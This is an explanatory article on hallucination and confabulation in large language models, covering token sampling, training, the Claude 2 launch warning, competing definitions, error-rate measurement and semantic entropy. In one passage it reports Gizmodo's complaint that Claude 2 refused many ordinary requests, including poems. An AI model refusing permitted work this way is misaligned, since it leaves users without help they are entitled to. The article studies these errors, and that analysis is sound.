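# Hallucination and confabulation in large language models: what the terms mean, how the errors are measured, and why newer training data does not remove them

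## How chatbots learn facts, and the 2023 warning about Claude 2

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. They answer questions on almost any subject, usually in fluent and confident prose, and some of the answers are false. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a *hallucination*. Some researchers and companies prefer *confabulation*, a medical term for filling gaps in knowledge with invented content, without intent to deceive.

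Outdated information does not fully explain why chatbots make false statements, so training on newer text does not eliminate them. Anthropic trained Claude 2 on newer text, but when it released the model in July 2023, it warned that the false statements would continue. The way a model produces a single answer helps explain why.

### From a question to an answer

Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, a short technical document on a later version of Claude 2, illustrates a test of factual recall with the question "What is the fifth most populous city in Bolivia?" It gives "Montero" as an example of an incorrect answer.

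The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Engadget's *Anthropic releases Claude 2, a more capable, less gullible AI chatbot* equates 100,000 tokens with around 75,000 words, or about one and a third tokens per English word on average. Each token has a number, and the model computes with these numbers.

The model uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the reply so far is "The fifth most populous city in Bolivia is", tokens that begin the name of a Bolivian city will have high probabilities, and nearly all others will be close to zero. The software picks one token without consulting a map or a census, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "Mont", then "ero" will almost certainly follow, and then the end of the sentence. The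 process repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply.

The picking step is called sampling, and developers can adjust it. The main setting is the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here is what that does to four candidate cities, with starting probabilities invented for the illustration:

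| City | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oruro | 40% | 52% | 33% |
| Sucre | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| Montero | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| Potosí | 8% | 2% | 15% |

A low temperature favours the most probable token, while a high one gives less probable tokens a better chance. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. The teaching notes *How LLMs Work* describe a second control, top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, such as 0.9. In the first column, Oruro, Sucre and Montero add up to 92%, so Potosí is excluded. Montero's chance then rises slightly, to about 22%.

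None of these controls uses information about which city is correct. A temperature of 0 makes replies more repeatable, but it doesn't correct errors in the probabilities themselves. If training had made Montero the most probable answer, the chatbot would name Montero almost every time.

### What training leaves in the model

The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, mostly in pretraining. Anthropic's developer glossary describes pretraining as training on a large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it, though in practice the unit is the token. The training program runs the model on a real passage and checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.61 for a probability of 20% and about 0.92 for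 40%. Finally, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to more text.

Training on a passage that ranks Bolivian cities by population slightly adjusts weights that passages on Peru, football and verb endings also adjust. The finished model has no separate entry for Bolivia's fifth-largest city that someone could read or correct. Instead, it has learned a tendency to give certain names a high probability after certain words, and that tendency can be strong, weak or wrong.

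The penalty also measures only how well the model's predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true, so a false sentence in the training data affects the weights just as a true one does. Models learn true facts because much of what people write is true and they write it repeatedly.

A model that has only been pretrained is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, according to Anthropic's glossary. Given the question about Bolivia, it may well continue with a second quiz question, since lists of quiz questions are common on the web. In post-training, developers address this by training the model on examples of good replies and by using reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score well more probable. The scores are often based on people's choices between competing replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training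 adjusts the same weights as pretraining, and it affects how likely the model is to reply that it is not sure. According to Anthropic, Claude 2.1 held back from answering far more often than Claude 2, without being a new base model.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, because the developer stopped collecting text. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so conversations don't change them, and only more training can add new facts to them. If a later census changes the ranking of Bolivia's cities, the model will still tend to give the old ranking, which is an outdated answer, meaning one that used to be true.

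A user can get around the cutoff by pasting a recent document into the conversation, and a developer can do so by connecting the model to web search. Both methods give the model new text without changing its weights. Without such text, the model works closed-book, meaning it answers from its weights alone. Claude 2 worked this way in 2023 unless a user supplied a text. TechNewsWorld reported that Claude 2 had no internet connection, while its competitors Bing and Bard could draw on newer information.

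### The launch of Claude 2

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023 as the successor to Claude 1.3. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023) that the training data now included material from 2022 and early 2023, which gave the model much more recent context. It could still make errors on topics that might be unfamiliar to it, and Anthropic's team warned that it might remain prone to "confabulations" or "hallucinations".

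Anthropic's website announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), does not include the warning. In it, the company cautioned only that Claude, like all current models, could generate "inappropriate responses", and advised against using AI assistants where health and well-being are involved. The warning seems to come from a technical paper that Anthropic released with the model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version of Its ‘Harmless’ AI* attributes to that paper both the training data update to 2022 and early 2023 and the caveat that, despite the update, the model "may still generate confabulations". Two outlets thus report both the newer data and the continued errors.

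Engadget reported that Claude 2 was supposed to produce "fewer hallucinations". This is consistent with the warning, since a model can produce fewer false statements than its predecessor and still produce many. Claude 2 also differed from Claude 1.3 in more than the age of its training data, so any drop in the error rate could have come from one of the other changes.

Claude 2's training cutoff was also slightly unclear. *Anthropic Claude* (2023), by the compliance firm Credo AI, quotes the Claude 2 model card as putting it in early 2023, while TechNewsWorld reported that the data ended abruptly in December 2022. In October 2023 the software developer Simon Willison (2023) copied a line from an Anthropic help page that reconciles the two dates. According to that page, Claude had trained on data up to December 2022 but "may know some events into early 2023". This would be consistent with training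 data that included less text from its final months. A declared cutoff is a rough guide at best, and researchers who test models sometimes find a different date.

Anthropic's announcement gives one concrete example of how the newer data helped. Sourcegraph, a company that makes programming tools, ran its coding assistant on Claude 2, which knew about newer software frameworks and libraries because it had trained on more recent data. A model whose data stops in 2021 has no information about a library released in 2022, and adding the library's documentation to the training data can correct the model's wrong answers about it.

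Gizmodo's article also describes a different kind of error. Dan Elton, an AI researcher, had found that an earlier version of Claude could invent a chemical. Adding text from 2022 would not have corrected this, because the chemical did not exist and there was no missing fact to supply. When Gizmodo asked Claude 2 the same question, it refused to answer. This removed the error, but the refusal looks more like an effect of post-training than of newer training data. Gizmodo complained that Claude 2 also refused many other requests, including requests for poems.

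Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave an explanation of the errors that does not depend on the age of the data. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...*, quotes her as saying that models are "really just sort of designed to predict the next word", and that they will do so inaccurately at some rate. This applies to the Bolivian question whether the census figures are a month old or ten years old. Her explanation is broader than SiliconANGLE's wording, which makes the warning sound as if it covers only topics the model is not aware of. If such gaps were the only cause, each update would shrink the problem, and the remaining errors would concern events after the cutoff or topics the data had missed.

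Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went further in the same article. She argued that language models only ever make things up, so when their output is correct, "that is by chance". This is too strong as a claim about success rates. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice section of the bar exam, where random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Pretraining does tie a model's probabilities to many facts. Bender's better point is that the same calculation produces correct and incorrect outputs, and nothing in it distinguishes them. She also predicted that as developers tune models to be right more often, the remaining errors will probably concern obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them.

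Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more hopeful. O'Brien reports that Altman told an audience in India in June 2023 that the problem would be much improved within a year and a half or two years (by mid-2025 at the latest), and that people would no longer be talking about it by then.

### Which wrong answers does newer data cure?

Anthropic has kept moving its training cutoffs forward. By June 2026, three years after Claude 2, the help page that Willison quoted, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, listed a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5. It still included a caution that the models may lack accurate information about later events.

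Anthropic still publishes the general warning after three years of updates. If stale data were the main source of wrong answers, those updates should have reduced the warning to that caution about recent events. The help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, as it stood in August 2026, warns that Claude can occasionally produce incorrect or misleading responses, and calls this "hallucinating". It gives two examples: Claude has not trained on the most up-to-date information in some subject and gets current events wrong, or it displays quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact.

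Anthropic uses one word for both errors, but they call for different remedies. Newer training text can correct the first, at least until the facts change again. It is hard to see how it could correct the second, because a quotation that nobody said won't appear in the data from any year. The help page leaves out a large class of errors between these two, which includes the one on the Bolivian question. The correct answer has long been in print, and the model may have trained on it and still put the wrong city first. Whether newer data helps with such questions, and how much, is less clear than either of Anthropic's examples suggests. The page also advises users to check the sources Claude cites when it searches the web, so having current text in the conversation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

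In a model report of 2 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes a closed-book test of factual questions on 41 subjects, with each reply marked as correct, incorrect or a refusal to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more incorrect ones. If both models faced the same questions, Sonnet 5.5 must have declined less often. On a score that weighs right answers against wrong ones, it ranked above Sonnet 5 and below the other Claude models in the test. A count of correct answers alone would have missed the increase in wrong ones. Anthropic does not say how much of the change came from the training data and how much from post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of newer data.

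## What counts as a hallucination

Anthropic's help page uses "hallucinating" for two errors, an invented quotation and an outdated answer. The invented quotation clearly counts, but some researchers would not call the outdated answer a hallucination. Some also apply the word to true statements, and others do not apply it to false statements that the model has hedged. They disagree partly because the word first described systems that reworked a given text, and researchers later applied it to chatbots, which often answer without a source text.

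### From translation to chatbots

In computer vision, "hallucination" has since the 2000s referred to a useful technique in which software adds plausible detail to a low-resolution image, typically of a face. Language researchers used the word for a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this use to 2019 work on machine translation by Lee and colleagues, in which changes to an input sentence made the system produce a translation unrelated to it. An output counted as a hallucination if it did not match the source text, whether or not it was true.

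*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied the same test to systems that reduce a BBC news article to one sentence. The paper counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any stretch of words that the article did not support, but allowed paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles, with three annotators for each summary, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. They also checked the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce the articles. These often contain true information that the article lacks, so this definition can count a careful journalist's accurate sentence as a hallucination.

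A test of this kind needs a source text, and a chatbot answering a question about Bolivian cities usually has none. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, describes how the definition broadened. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues still defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or "unfaithful to the provided source content". Other surveys then extended the source to include established facts about the world. Meta had already gone further in July 2021, when it warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". That definition drops the source text and requires the model to sound confident.

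### Two pairs of terms

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations by where the unsupported material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, while an *extrinsic* one adds material that the document does not contain. One article they used reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It names Boris Johnson as the current mayor and Labour's Sadiq Khan as the likely rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the name and the office both appear in the article, but the article does not say that Khan held the office. Another summary dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article never gives the year, but correct. A third summary called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic and wrong.

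Later surveys distinguish the two types more sharply, calling a statement intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if nobody can verify it from the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a clear example of contradiction, in which an article states that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary claims that the FDA rejected it. The summary about Khan is harder to classify under these newer definitions because the article does not say whether he had ever been mayor.

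The other pair, *factuality* and *faithfulness* errors, comes from a 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to detect hallucinations, adopts it. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world. In *HAD*'s example, a chatbot asked to list three pretrained language models names BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF, but TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words by how often they occur. A faithfulness error conflicts with the text or instructions the model was given, or adds content they do not support. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the summary says the company exceeded them. *HAD* also counts contradictions within a single reply as faithfulness errors.

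The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent. Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are both defined by an output's relation to a source, so in a summary both are faithfulness errors. Factuality concerns the output's relation to the world, so an unfaithful statement can still be true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, allowed for this when they labelled the names and other entities in machine-written summaries of BBC articles as non-hallucinated, factual hallucinations, non-factual hallucinations or intrinsic hallucinations. By these labels "2016" is a factual hallucination and "Nigel" a non-factual one. They then trained a summariser with rewards for factual content, which discourages false additions but still allows true ones.

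Whether a summariser should add true details is a separate question. Maynez and colleagues thought it should be allowed to if the details are correct and improve the summary, as when a sports reporter draws on knowledge of the game. Allowing this was risky in 2020, because more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong.

An output can also be faithful but untrue, as when a chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. When the source is false, a correct answer can count as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues give a model a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town and ask where, according to the document, the Games were held. The model answers "Paris", which is true, but they class it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

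"Extrinsic" has two other meanings. Bang and colleagues use it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use it for output that is factually wrong. The correct date "2016" is therefore extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but not for Yona and colleagues. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucinations" is hard to interpret unless the paper defines the term.

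### Four conditions and eight hard cases

Authors build their definitions from four conditions: falsity, lack of support, plausibility and confidence. Most require two or three of them.

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

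Their solution is to make every evaluation name three things:

- a reference world, which fixes what counts as true, such as a document, a database or the real world;
- a view, meaning the part of that world the model can see;
- a conflict policy, which settles which source prevails when two disagree.

The evaluator splits the output into individual claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For a closed-book question about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference world is the official record and the view is empty. A model that names Haruki Murakami has hallucinated, because Jon Fosse won.

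The broadest version of this condition ignores the form of the reply. Cossio reports a definition by other researchers in which every input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates whenever it gives a different one. Under that definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination if an answer exists. The same researchers prove that every computable language model must hallucinate in this sense by constructing, for any such model, a set of correct answers that its outputs fail to match. The theorem covers wrong answers of every kind, so it doesn't show how often a model will state a falsehood as fact.

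The older criterion for a hallucination is that the output lacks support, and Bang and colleagues have revived it for chatbots. They count an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. In their example of an unsupported answer, a model praises the novels in stock at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. They do not count an answer that matches the training data as a hallucination, even if it is now out of date.

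*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits Augenstein and colleagues with an argument for separating hallucination from factuality. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the system, whereas judging hallucination requires only comparing the reply with the evidence the model was supposed to use. This comparison is hard in practice because outsiders seldom know exactly what a model trained on. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and that no model has trained on facts about things that do not exist.

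If a hallucination is an unsupported statement, a true statement can be one too. In the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a "procedural hallucination" as a reply whose statements are all true but have no basis in the training data. Such a reply is correct by coincidence, which they argue makes the model unreliable.

Many definitions of hallucination include plausibility. Li and colleagues require a "seemingly plausible" reply, and Xu and colleagues one that appears credible. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, object that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output seems plausible. They replace plausibility with confidence, as do Yona and colleagues. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, likewise describe hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with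 high confidence. Kim and colleagues call a reply confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so confidence in their sense depends on the reply's wording, not the model's internal probabilities.

The table applies these conditions to eight cases. The authors discuss some of these cases, and the remaining entries follow from their definitions. The table has no column for plausibility because all eight replies could be plausible.

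| Case | False? | Unsupported? | Stated as fact? | A hallucination for | Not a hallucination for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky guess at a birthday | No | Yes | Yes | Li and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| A true detail absent from the document being summarised | No | Yes, by the document | Yes | Maynez and colleagues | Yona and colleagues |
| A false claim copied faithfully from a retrieved page | Yes | No | Yes | Kim and colleagues, if the world is the standard | Bang and colleagues |
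| An office-holder who has since left | Yes | No, the training data supports it | Yes | Kim and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
| An arithmetic slip, such as 17 × 24 = 398 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Xu and colleagues, as flawed reasoning | Yona and colleagues leave reasoning errors out of scope |
| An invented citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of them | None |
| "I think it may be 1912", when the year was 1911 | The year is | Yes | No | Li and colleagues, by their formal definition | Kim and colleagues; Yona and colleagues |
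| Fiction written on request | Only if read literally | Yes | No | Maynez and colleagues, in a neutral sense | Xu and colleagues |

Only the invented citation counts as a hallucination under every definition. The everyday definition covers the first six cases, since each is false or unsupported and stated as fact, but not the last two.

Definitions differ most over an outdated answer that names a former office-holder as the current one. Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination, because the model has reproduced its training data correctly. Kim and colleagues do, and they name missing current information as one cause of the errors they call confabulations. Neither group is mistaken about how models work, but they apply different tests. Bang and colleagues ask whether the model reproduced its evidence, while Kim and colleagues ask whether the answer would misinform a user.

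"Hallucination" has become a more negative term, as the case of fiction shows. Maynez and colleagues wrote that open-ended writing *requires* a model to hallucinate, meaning only that it has to supply content it wasn't given. The word now almost always refers to a fault, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude "artistic or creative fiction" from their definition.

Liu and colleagues say their framework covers all the earlier definitions, but the second row is hard to fit. If the reference world is the document alone, a true detail that the document omits should be classed as unknown, and their rule counts only false claims as hallucinations. To reproduce the result of Maynez and colleagues, an evaluator would have to add a rule that anything missing from the document is false. The retrieved page is easier to fit because the conflict policy determines the answer. Copying a false page is a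 hallucination if the policy gives the real world priority, but not if it gives retrieved pages priority over everything else.

Some taxonomies are broader than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues distinguish 11 types, including leaving out details from a source, repeating oneself and missing a required length or tone. Cossio's list includes ethical violations. These may all be real failings in a chatbot, but a single count that included them would be a poor measure of how often it misinforms people.

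### Should the word cover only confident errors?

Kim and colleagues argue that "hallucination" should refer only to errors stated without expressed uncertainty, because these are more dangerous. A reader who sees "1912" has no reason to check the year, unlike one who sees "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912." Only 35% of the papers in their audit defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, although nearly all the authors they surveyed thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty.

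Kim and colleagues also found that grouping expressed uncertainty with confident error distorts tests of remedies. Seven of the detection methods they examined use signs of uncertainty to spot hallucinations. When models were told to give only an answer, these methods gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to cases of expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 and 0.43 for the two kinds of confident error. A detector can therefore appear effective by flagging replies that already express uncertainty. The scores varied widely between methods, so their order is more informative than the exact gaps.

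Yona and colleagues also argue that a model can avoid hallucinating and still be useful if only unqualified errors count as hallucinations. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a large group of answers and is right about 60% of them, but can't tell which. If every error counted, the model could avoid hallucinating only by withholding the whole group, including the correct answers. Under the narrower definition, it can give all the answers and mark them as uncertain, which makes a wrong one what the researchers call "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

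They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong to estimate how many correct answers it would lose by declining uncertain questions. To bring its error rate down to 5% this way, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers. The simulation assumed confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the weaker methods in the literature. With scores as good as the best they found for realistic factual questions, the model still lost about 28% of its correct answers.

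Taken literally, this definition would let a model avoid hallucinating entirely by beginning every answer with "I may be wrong." Just as many answers would be false, and users would learn nothing from the warning. Yona and colleagues anticipate this by asking for hedges that reflect the model's actual uncertainty about each answer, so that "I am uncertain" means it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Kim and colleagues report hedged replies as a separate figure, which seems easier because it only requires counting hedges. Checking whether a hedge is sincere requires sampling the same question many times.

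Even when a model's hedging reflects its actual uncertainty, the model can still be consistently confident in something false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. These errors still count as hallucinations under the restricted definition. Yona and colleagues also respond to the complaint that users prefer decisive answers, arguing that a model can flag one date or one line of code instead of hedging its whole reply.

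Liu and colleagues favour a broad term. They argue that translation, summarisation, question answering and web-browsing agents all involve the same kind of failure, a claim that conflicts with a reference world. Treating these failures together explains patterns that separate definitions hide. Giving a model retrieved documents lets it see more of the reference world, which helps a great deal when the answer is a fact in a document and much less when it depends on the state of a running program. A model can also improve at faithful summaries while getting worse at facts, because the two tests use different reference worlds. Liu and colleagues add that the word is too well established to ban.

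Bang and colleagues would object that a broad term obscures the difference between remedies that need to stay distinct. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invented content without adding knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge but does not teach the model to recognize what it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues can answer that an evaluation keeps the remedies apart without separate terms if it specifies its reference world. This is a fair reply for evaluations that do so, but many existing ones leave the reference world implicit.

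The two camps' views on hedged answers are closer than their slogans are. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and leave it outside their framework unless it includes a testable probability, such as "70% likely". They object mainly to the idea that better calibration would solve the problem. In their example, a web-browsing agent that fails to notice a "Submit" button can avoid hallucinating by admitting that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still fails the task. Yona and colleagues would agree, since they describe honest hedging as a complement to better knowledge, not a replacement for it.

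Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases in which a model may register its uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded it for doing so. Under their formal rule, however, any false claim in the output is a hallucination, whatever caused it, so an evaluator who followed the rule would have to count these errors too.

### How the definition changes a reported rate

The share of errors that count as hallucinations can depend heavily on how uncertainty is treated. Kim and colleagues asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, closed-book factual questions. They then reworded each question that a model had got wrong and sorted these questions by how the model responded across the versions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 98% of these questions counted as hallucinations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited the model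 to say "I don't know", the figures were 68% and 32%. Under a definition that treats every wrong answer as a hallucination, the hallucination figure would have been 100% in both cases.

That drop of 30 percentage points does not necessarily mean the models became 30 points more candid in ordinary use, because each label covers all versions of a question rather than a single reply. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never got it right and admitted doubt in at least one version, even if it was confidently wrong in all the others.

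Whether a hallucination is defined as a false statement or an unsupported one can matter just as much, but not always. The choice would have made little difference to the count of extrinsic hallucinations in the 2020 summaries, since more than 90% of them were false as well as unsupported. It would matter more for a system that usually adds correct background. Maynez and colleagues found that the models with pretraining had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true, so the gap between the two counts may have widened as models have learned more facts.

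A model's hallucination rate depends on which definition is used. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of the 40 wrong answers, it hedges 10 and states 30 as fact. Five of those 30 are outdated answers that match its training data, and nothing in the data supports the other 25. As a share of all 100 answers, the hallucination rate is 40% if every wrong answer counts, 30% if only wrong answers stated as fact count, and 25% if those answers must also lack support in the training data.

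Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to hedge 12 of the 30 wrong answers it used to state as fact. The rate of confident errors falls from 30% to 18%, but the chatbot still gets 40 questions wrong. The developer could truthfully announce that it had reduced hallucinations by 40%, the same figure Liu and colleagues use when they ask what such claims measure.

If newer training data corrected the original chatbot's five outdated answers and changed nothing else, the first rate would fall from 40% to 35% and the second from 30% to 25%. The third would stay at 25%, although users would get five more correct answers.

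## What confabulation means, and two tests for it

The 2023 warning about Claude 2 mentioned "confabulations" as well as "hallucinations". "Confabulation" comes from psychiatry and neurology, where it describes patients sincerely reporting things that never happened. Language model researchers have since given it two narrower meanings, which can contradict each other. One team uses it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and another uses it for answers that stay wrong however the question is worded. Both teams trace confabulation to missing knowledge, which newer training data might seem to supply.

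### The clinical meaning

Berlyne (1972), in *Confabulation*, complained that psychiatrists used the term without examining it closely. He defined it as a "falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness" in a patient whose memory loss has a physical cause. Later descriptions also cover the patient's intentions, which this definition leaves out. Moscovitch, in a book chapter also titled *Confabulation*, calls it "honest lying" because the patient typically does not intend to deceive and is unaware that the account is false.

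Moscovitch's main example is HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to his frontal lobes after a brain haemorrhage and surgery. In a 1987 interview, HW said that he had been married for about four months, although his records showed more than 30 years. He also said, correctly, that he had four children. When the interviewer asked how he had managed this in four months, HW laughed and said that he and his wife had adopted them. Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation and the adoptions secondary ones, which HW produced to reconcile his first answer with having four children.

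People often explain confabulation as filling a gap in memory, but Moscovitch thinks this fits only the secondary kind. It doesn't explain why HW said four months in the first place. Moscovitch instead thinks that the patient's search of memory goes wrong and the patient fails to check the result before speaking. *Stranger than Fiction*, which appears to describe the same man under the name Henry, is closer to the popular view. It says he fills gaps in his past with hypotheses that are plausible given what he knows. Confabulation in chatbots is usually defined as filling a gap in knowledge with invented content, so the definition assumes one side of a clinical dispute.

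Some features of the clinical condition carry over to chatbots better than others. Patients can confabulate about history and geography as well as their own lives, according to Moscovitch. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* explains that Berlyne recognized a "momentary" form of confabulation that questions can provoke. Chatbots likewise make many of their errors in reply to questions. However, the most common error among Moscovitch's patients is to give no answer.

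### Confabulation, hallucination or bullshit?

The main argument for "confabulation" is that "hallucination" implies perception. In medicine, a person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on theories of memory, treats confabulation as the corresponding failure of memory. A closed-book chatbot produces a fluent account from what training left in its weights, not from a scene it could misperceive, so its account is closer to HW's answers than to a hallucination.

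But "confabulation" implies a memory and a self. According to Moscovitch's list of features, a patient's confabulations are typically mostly about the patient and draw on real experiences, whereas a language model has no personal past to misremember. The phrase "without intent to deceive" distinguishes HW from a liar, but it is less informative about a program, since a program that has no intentions would meet the condition whatever it produced. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", which avoids the medical comparison but can suggest deliberate invention.

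The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the term "confabulation" for its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The term covers false content that a system presents with confidence, as well as output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the system's earlier statements. NIST treats "hallucination" as a colloquial name for the same thing. Its definition of confabulation is therefore about as broad as the everyday sense of "hallucination" and omits the clinical definition's requirements about memory.

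Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the term "hallucination" and also deny that chatbots lie. They borrow "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents what he believes to be true, while Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether his statements are true. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false and that the bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts. He must, however, deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is really trying to do.

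Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbots produce text that looks factual without any concern for whether it is true. This fits pretraining, which rewards a model for matching its training text whether or not that text is true. Frankfurt also requires a bullshitter to hide their purpose, and it is less clear that a chatbot could do this. In answer, Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit, the weaker of which, "soft" bullshit, requires only indifference to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and ChatGPT is not an agent. It recommends looking instead at how the system is built, and argues that the danger is a program that simulates expertise without logical grounding.

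Hicks and colleagues apply "bullshit" to the overall activity of language models, including their correct answers, so the term cannot be used to count errors.

Their argument does bear on training data. As worded in a published *Correction* to the article, connecting a model to a database doesn't work because, if the model trains on the database, the database's words only affect the probability of the next word. This is right about the mechanism, but training improves answers through the same mechanism, by making the correct word more probable. The argument therefore shows only that accurate training text can't guarantee accurate answers.

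### Wrong answers that vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give "confabulation" a definition that a computer can test. Confabulations are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D, even with identical instructions.

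The definition excludes several other sources of false statements. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data, make the same reasoning error every time, or produce a falsehood because training rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these errors have different causes and that grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful.

Their test measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, as opposed to wording. It has three steps:

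1. **Sampling.** The software puts the same question to the model several times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1, and one more at a temperature of 0.1 to serve as the model's best answer, which they graded for accuracy.
2. **Clustering.** A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as replies to a question about the French capital.
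3. **Calculating the entropy.** The software works out the probability *p* of each cluster, multiplies it by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The total is the *semantic entropy*, in units called nats.

Suppose someone asks in which year a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1911. Ten samples fall into three meanings, in the proportions 5, 3 and 2:

| Meaning | Samples | Share (*p*) | −*p* ln *p* |
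|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1912 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| It opened in 1911 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| It opened in 1921 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. The clustering step prevents differences in phrasing from raising the score. Ten differently worded sentences that all give 1912 would score 2.30 if the software counted each wording separately, but their semantic entropy is 0.

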